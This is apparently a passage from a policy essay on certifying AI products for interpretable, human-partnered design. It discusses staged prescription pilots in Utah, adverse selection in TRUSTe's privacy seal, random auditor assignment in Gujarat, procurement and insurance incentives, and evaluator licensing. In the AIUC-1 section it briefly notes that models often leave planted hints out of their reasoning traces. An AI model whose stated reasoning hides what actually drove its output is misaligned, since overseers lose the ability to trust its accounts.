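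Some training to the test benefits customers, as when a developer redesigns its screen so that recruiters catch more errors of every kind, including unfamiliar ones. This is a good reason to give most weight to how well real users do on new cases. A developer can improve the wording of an explanation without helping anyone, but it would struggle to get several hundred strangers to catch errors they hadn't seen before unless the product helped them.

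### Utah's staged permission

A certifier doesn't have to approve every use of a product at once. Utah is trying a gradual approach with an AI that prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages in the pilot, which the company Nolla Health runs:

| Stage | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
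| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| After that | Reviews a sample each week |

The AI can only choose from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. The pilot, which ends on 5 October 2027, is a sensible way to limit harm while evidence builds up, and a certifier could adapt it. For example, the hiring assistant might start by only summarising CVs, then rank them, and later set some aside, with a recruiter checking less at each stage. To stay human-partnered, it would have to leave the hiring decisions to people.

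The numbers of patients provide less assurance than they might seem to. As a rule of thumb, if nobody finds a serious error in *n* cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. That is 3% after 100 faultless prescriptions and 0.5% after 600. Weekly samples may also miss errors. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week and 1% were wrong, a doctor who checked 50 of them would have a 60% chance of finding no errors.

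These figures also assume that the doctor notices every error. Nolla says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations, but that would be stronger evidence if they chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Planting a few wrong prescriptions in the review queue, and removing them before they reached a patient, would show how closely the doctors were reading. The company also has a financial reason to want less review. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), which would pay for less than two minutes of a doctor's time at $3 a minute.

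An earlier Utah pilot shows why independent evidence matters at each stage. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes Doctronic's system, which renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every refill and that each agreement of this kind was "a controlled test".

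Results from the first five months suggested that the AI generally agreed with doctors. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since started an independent review.

A certifier could improve on this by making each new stage depend on results as well as patient numbers, and by returning the product to an earlier stage if the results got worse. For instance, it might let the hiring assistant set CVs aside only after recruiters had caught 85% of the planted errors in its rankings. The certificate still wouldn't override the law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's system needs approval as a medical device.

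### Whether anyone can measure interpretability well enough

A sceptic could object that certification is premature. The faithfulness rates in Young's study depended partly on the scoring method, and Méloux and colleagues reported plausible explanations of networks that had learned nothing. If researchers can't agree on how to measure faithfulness, no test could fully support a seal reading "interpretable".

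That argument is strong against a general seal but much weaker against a certificate for one product and one use. Such a certificate might read: "Recruiters using version 4.2 to screen English CVs for office jobs caught 85% of planted errors (likely range 80% to 89%) and wrongly rejected 6% of sound scores." People can check that statement without a theory of interpretability. Because the planted errors are factual, they also don't need to agree on who the best candidate was.

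Narrow certificates have a serious weakness because assessors can only plant errors they have thought of. A test designed by someone who hadn't considered asthma would have missed the fault in the pneumonia model, which was visible in the model's terms. For an additive model, an assessor can and should both plant errors and read every term. Reading every term isn't possible for a language model, so its certificate would leave more unknown.

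The approach also suits hiring, lending and prescription renewals better than general chatbots. Those three are better places to start because the same task recurs thousands of times and an assessor can check the facts behind each output. A general chatbot has so many uses that a certifier would need hundreds of separate tests, and a pass in one would be little evidence of how it would do on the others.

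## Who should certify, and what would make developers apply

Developers usually choose and pay the body that certifies them, which gives it a reason to be lenient. The best-known privacy seal of the early web ended up on sites that were worse, on average, than sites without it. In a trial with polluting factories in India, auditors became far more honest once someone other than the factories assigned them, paid them and checked their work. Certifiers of AI would need similar rules. They would also need applicants, but some of the strongest incentives to apply, such as protection from lawsuits, are worth most to developers with bad products.

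### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices for up to $7,999 a year, and its members could show its seal on their registration and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) investigated whether the sites with the seal were the safe ones.

He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software visited websites, gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, Edelman found:

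| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Certified sites were still more likely to be untrustworthy when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail tests of trustworthiness. One certified site, Maxmoolah, promised "free" gifts, and an email address registered there received 485 messages a week.

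A seal helps users identify trustworthy sites only if those sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Here, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A famous, honest shop probably gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. A site that sends its users a lot of junk mail has more to gain if it can pass, and TRUSTe made passing easy. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves, and its rules didn't limit how much email a site sent or what its downloads did. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led it to require any change.

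TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. But an 88% pass rate is a weak deterrent. In the worked example of the AI assistants, developers of bad systems gained by applying if more than 12.5% of those systems passed.

Customers seem to have read TRUSTe's seal as a general sign of good conduct, even though TRUSTe could have said that it covered privacy policies and not junk mail. A seal marked "explainable AI" could mislead people in the same way.

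The seal was apparently worth its price to companies, since they could measure its effect by showing it to only some visitors, and hundreds of them renewed every year. Edelman also cites a 2003 study by Baye and Morgan in which merchants with a seal on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers. This is better evidence than surveys about imaginary products that labels affect sales, but it also shows that a label can increase sales without being accurate.

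The share of TRUSTe's members that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman judged past members by their later behaviour, so the early figures are approximate. He suggests that honest founding members gave the seal a good reputation, and that untrustworthy sites could profit from it because users were slow to notice the change in membership. If an AI's explanations were unfaithful, its users might never notice.

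TRUSTe's rival, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely and required them to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members look better than average, but the difference could be chance because there were only three bad sites. BBBOnLine charged about as much as TRUSTe but had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. So a strict certifier can be honest and still fail to attract enough business.

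### Auditors whom the factories couldn't choose

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

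- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000, less than an honest audit would usually have cost.
- Engineering colleges that didn't compete for this work repeated 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

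Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, often by a small margin. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better firms.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

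Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some checks. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. But AI assessors often have the same conflict of interest, and unfaithful explanations may be harder to detect than water pollution.

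### Choosing, paying and checking AI assessors

A certifier of AI could copy this system fairly closely. Suppose a public body keeps a list of qualified assessors. When the developer of the hiring assistant applies, the body draws an assessor at random, charges the developer a flat fee and pays the assessor the same amount whether the product passes or fails. Another team then repeats some of the tests.

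Under these rules, OpenAI couldn't have picked Goodfire, a company it had considered buying, as one of its outside evaluators. Goodfire may do the job honestly, but if someone else had chosen it, outsiders would have less reason to doubt its honesty.

The repeats needn't be very expensive. If 246 recruiters each cost €200 for a day, an error-catching test costs about €49,000. Repeating one test in five adds an average of about €10,000 per product, bringing the total to about €60,000.

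A single disagreement between two teams would be weak evidence of leniency, because each result has a margin of error of 5 percentage points and two honest teams could easily differ by 7. But over 20 repeats, chance would rarely move the average difference by more than 2 points. If an assessor's catch rates averaged 4 points higher than the repeats, the certifier could reasonably suspect leniency and pay the assessor less or stop using it. The certifier could also check whether unusually many results fall just above the pass mark, as Duflo and colleagues did with pollution readings just below the legal limit.

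Edelman also suggests publishing complaints about certified sites and making certifiers liable for negligent approvals. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certificates, so it risked little by approving a bad site. It also earned a fee only if it approved the applicant. A flat fee, charged whatever the decision, removes that incentive to approve, but liability would give certifiers a further reason to be careful.

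### The certifiers consumers approve of

In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch asked 404 people in the UK how much they would approve of different certifiers. Each participant considered one kind of certifier for eight uses of AI, such as reading medical images, predicting crime and pricing mortgages. Every participant read that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards.

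| Certifier | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Independent company | 4.19 |
| The developer itself | 4.17 |

Only the government's lead over the independent company and the developer was statistically significant. The lead was clear in health and safety, but not in finance or in social decisions such as allocating housing. The researchers chose the UK partly because its people had little trust in their government, so the lead might be larger elsewhere.

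The tiny gap in approval between an independent company and the developer itself is bad news for anyone selling independent assessments. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference. If customers don't understand it either, a developer gains little goodwill by paying for an outside check instead of certifying its own product. A public body that assigned private assessors might solve this by combining the government's popularity with the assessors' expertise. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't test mixed arrangements, and people who approve of a certifier won't necessarily buy what it certifies.

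### Preference in public purchasing

Governments could create demand by favouring certified products in their purchasing. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by experts from universities, companies and non-profits, argues that nobody will invest in certification without signs of demand. It calls for governments to take the lead, with help from private organisations with large purchasing budgets.

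The number of tenders needed to justify certification depends on how strongly buyers prefer certified products. Suppose a certificate costs €60,000 and raises a developer's chance of winning a €1 million contract by 10 percentage points. If the developer would make €200,000 on the contract, the certificate is worth €20,000 per tender, so the developer needs three such tenders to break even. Ten hospitals would give developers a good reason to apply if they all accepted the same certificate instead of each setting its own test.

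Developers pay for the certificate at first, but taxpayers may end up paying through higher bids, or through weaker competition if some firms stop bidding. The preference is also easy to abuse. A supplier could persuade an agency to ask for a certificate that no other supplier holds, or certify one version of its product and deliver another. A busy purchasing officer might accept a certificate for the company's management instead of error-catching results, which take longer to check.

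Agencies can prevent some of this by accepting equivalent evidence from any qualified assessor and specifying the certified version in the contract. They could also plant errors themselves after delivery. If hospital staff catch 60% of them when the certified rate was 85%, the contract could entitle the hospital to a refund.

### Insurance tied to a certificate

An insurer that pays for an AI's mistakes has a reason to find out how often the AI makes them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, has built a business on this idea. Its founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance gives companies a financial incentive to reduce risk, and that insurers can often insist on particular precautions.

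AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents and had 51 requirements in its July 2026 version. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), an account by the first audit firm that AIUC accredited:

1. The developer decides which agent to certify, and AIUC helps it find and fix gaps.
2. AIUC tests the agent for problems such as invented answers, leaked data and unsafe actions.
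3. An accredited auditor reviews the developer's policies, records and technical safeguards.
4. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. It repeats its tests every quarter, and the audit takes place every year.

LRQA, another assessment firm, names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says the certificate allowed leading insurers to offer it AI-specific cover for the first time (InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). Lovable, whose agent builds software for people who may not be able to program, got the certificate in August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that customers are covered through the Lloyd's of London insurance market against the failures the standard is meant to prevent, and describes corporate purchasing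 departments as the target. These cases suggest that certification can help developers and their customers get insurance, but they don't show that it increases sales.

AIUC-1 does little to reward interpretable or human-partnered design. In *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), AIUC lists human review of risky outputs, ways for users to intervene and transparency documents as optional. It also warns that reasoning traces can give false assurance, and recommends keeping records of what an agent did and who approved it. This is good advice because models often leave planted hints out of their reasoning, but a record that an agent refunded the wrong customer doesn't show why the agent chose that customer.

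The company's several roles are a bigger worry. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The developer chooses the auditor and decides what the certificate covers. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

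AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. This is an advantage over TRUSTe, which accepted no responsibility for its members. The size of the advantage depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears and how much other insurers bear. AIUC could strengthen its case by assigning auditors at random and having another organisation repeat some of its tests.

Even an honest insurer will reward a design only as far as it reduces claims. Suppose a refund agent causes a €500,000 loss once in 50 years on average, an expected cost of €10,000 a year. If a clearer display helps staff prevent half of those losses, the insurer saves €5,000 a year and can cut the premium by up to that much. At the full discount, the display is worth adding only if it costs less than €5,000 a year.

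Insurance works much less well for the hiring assistant. An applicant whom the assistant wrongly rejects will probably never find out, so she won't make a claim. The insurer therefore saves nothing if a better design prevents the mistake. A faithful explanation could even cost the insurer money by showing her that she has a case. Insurers may thus encourage developers to prevent the mistakes that customers notice and to say little about the rest.

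Developers may soon have less need for a certificate to get insurance. McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, reports that the insurer CFC has explicitly added AI to its intellectual property policy. If insurers offer broad cover based on a questionnaire, developers could skip certification tests. Insurers with good claims data might eventually undercut those insurers by charging less to cover certified products, but this will take years for new kinds of AI.

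### Protection from lawsuits

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI systems. The bill stalled in the state Senate's Appropriations Committee that year, so it provides no evidence of which developers would have applied.

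The TRUSTe problem may well recur. Suppose a careful developer expects to pay €100,000 in damages over the life of a certificate, and a careless one €1 million. If a €60,000 certificate gave complete protection, the careful developer would gain €40,000 by passing and the careless one €940,000. Applying would be worthwhile for the careless developer if it had more than a 6% chance of passing. A certificate that shields developers from lawsuits therefore needs a stricter test than one that only attracts customers.

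If the certifier made a mistake, people injured by the AI would lose compensation. Developers could also look for the most lenient approved certifier. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but that power alone didn't keep auditors honest.

Weaker protection would limit the damage. Courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Lawmakers could limit this presumption to the version and kinds of error that the assessor tested, and withdraw it from developers who hid known faults. Injured people would also need a right to see the system's records, since they could hardly prove carelessness without them. That right would give developers another reason to keep records that people can follow.

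### Help with the cost for small firms

A €60,000 assessment costs €600 per customer for a developer with 100 customers, and €6 for one with 10,000. Without help paying for it, small developers could lose sales to certified rivals with worse products.

One remedy is for a government to pay part of the fee, but the fee also helps keep bad products out. If a subsidy cut the fee in the worked example from 10 to 2, a bad system would be worth submitting with a 2.5% chance of passing, rather than 12.5%.

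A refund for products that pass would work better. If developers paid 10 and got 8 back on passing, that rate would be about 11%, and the developer of a good system would still pay only 2 overall. Some small firms couldn't afford to pay up front, so the government could lend them the fee and cancel most of the debt if they passed.

Taxpayers or larger developers would have to fund the refunds. A large company might try to qualify through a small subsidiary, which the certifier could prevent by counting the whole group's revenue. The certifier could also cut costs for everyone by keeping a permanent panel of recruiters and a stock of secret test cases. None of this gives a developer a reason to apply if its customers don't care about the certificate, so subsidies only make sense alongside another incentive.

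### Making certification compulsory

Developers of the worst products are unlikely to volunteer for an honest test, whatever the subsidy, but a legal requirement would include them.

Compulsion doesn't guarantee honest results, however. Gujarat's audits were compulsory when 29% of the readings were false. Only 64% to 74% of the plants in each group submitted an audit in a given year, even though the penalty for not doing so was closure and disconnection from water and electricity. Some of the others claimed that the rule didn't apply to them. AI developers could likewise claim exemption by calling a hiring assistant a "search tool", and under the EU's AI Act most of them will assess their own products anyway.

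Every developer would bear the cost and pass some of it on to customers. Small developers would suffer most, and their larger competitors might welcome that. A government could start with products that affect many people, because a tool that screens 500,000 applicants a year can do far more harm than one that screens 500. The number of people affected is a better threshold than revenue, since a small firm can sell a widely used product.

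A law could also keep a bad design in use. If a government had required in 2025 that people approve every action by a coding agent, developers would have had to keep their permission requests even after they had software that caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring a result, such as catching 80% of planted errors, and leaving the design to the developer. But a developer might meet that target with software alone, so lawmakers who also want people to choose a system's aims, or rejected applicants to be able to correct their files, have to require those things separately. The control test, in which recruiters try to correct a record and undo a decision, would suit such a requirement because it doesn't prescribe a screen or button.

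Voluntary schemes leave more room to experiment than compulsory ones, and a failed experiment harms fewer developers. But certifiers have to compete for applicants, which can favor lax standards. BBBOnLine's strict scheme closed while TRUSTe's lax one carried on. It would be sensible to try the tests in public purchasing first, then publish how well they predict errors in real use, and make them compulsory for important decisions only if they work.

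### Whether evaluators need a licence

If a certificate has legal force, someone must decide who may issue it. This question became part of a dispute in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to *The Next Web*'s *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

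Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. They also had reason to dislike a provision that would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the provision's wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Although the bill concerned the dangers of advanced models, the argument about evaluators also applies to hiring software.

A licence can set a minimum level of skill for evaluators and give them something to lose if they lie. But the Certification Working Group warns that too few experts understand both AI and certification, so strict licensing could create long queues or leave a handful of firms in control. AIUC's submission warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence", where many buyers are wrong about the same thing at once. AIUC sells assessments and might benefit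 from looser entry rules, but its concern is reasonable.

Gujarat's experience suggests that both sides could rely too much on the licence. Its auditors already had to hold relevant degrees, renew their certification every two years and stop auditing a plant after three consecutive years. They still misreported almost three readings in ten until the researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

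A licence would be more useful as part of those changes, because a regulator that assigns evaluators at random needs a list of competent ones. If developers could choose and pay unlicensed evaluators, they would have both of the freedoms that caused problems in Gujarat. Anthropic would be among the companies evaluated, so its preference for lighter rules deserves some scepticism.

The bill's high bar for blocking a model could also limit what honest evaluations achieve. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the regulator acted on bad readings. A developer that expects no consequences can accept an honest evaluation and ignore it.

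### Which incentive suits which product

The right incentive depends mainly on whether the buyer suffers from the AI's mistakes and can discover them:

| Product | Most suitable incentive | Who should choose the assessor | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | Proof required for any claim about explanations, plus a voluntary label | Public body | Developers stop making claims |
| Business software | Purchasing preference and insurance | Large buyers or insurers | Harm to outsiders goes uncounted |
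| Loans, jobs and medical treatment | Legal requirement, with refunds for small firms | Regulator, at random | Weak enforcement or a frozen design |

For consumer apps, insurance and protection from lawsuits are weak incentives because most losses are too small to justify a claim. Testing every use of a general chatbot would be impractical, but a regulator could require any developer that advertises faithful explanations to prove that they are faithful in the advertised uses. Some developers would stop advertising them, and those with good evidence would then stand out.

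Voluntary incentives work best for business software. A company that loses money when an agent refunds the wrong customers has a reason to pay for a better display, and it can plant errors to check whether the certificate was accurate. Purchasing rules can create initial demand for certified products, and insurers can reward products that prove to cause fewer losses.

Neither incentive protects an applicant or borrower who is wrongly rejected, since that person chose neither the software nor the insurer and may never learn of the mistake. Compulsory testing by assessors whom the regulator assigns and checks is easiest to justify in these cases. Limited protection from lawsuits could follow once the tests had proved reliable. If it came earlier, the people with the least say in choosing the system would bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes.
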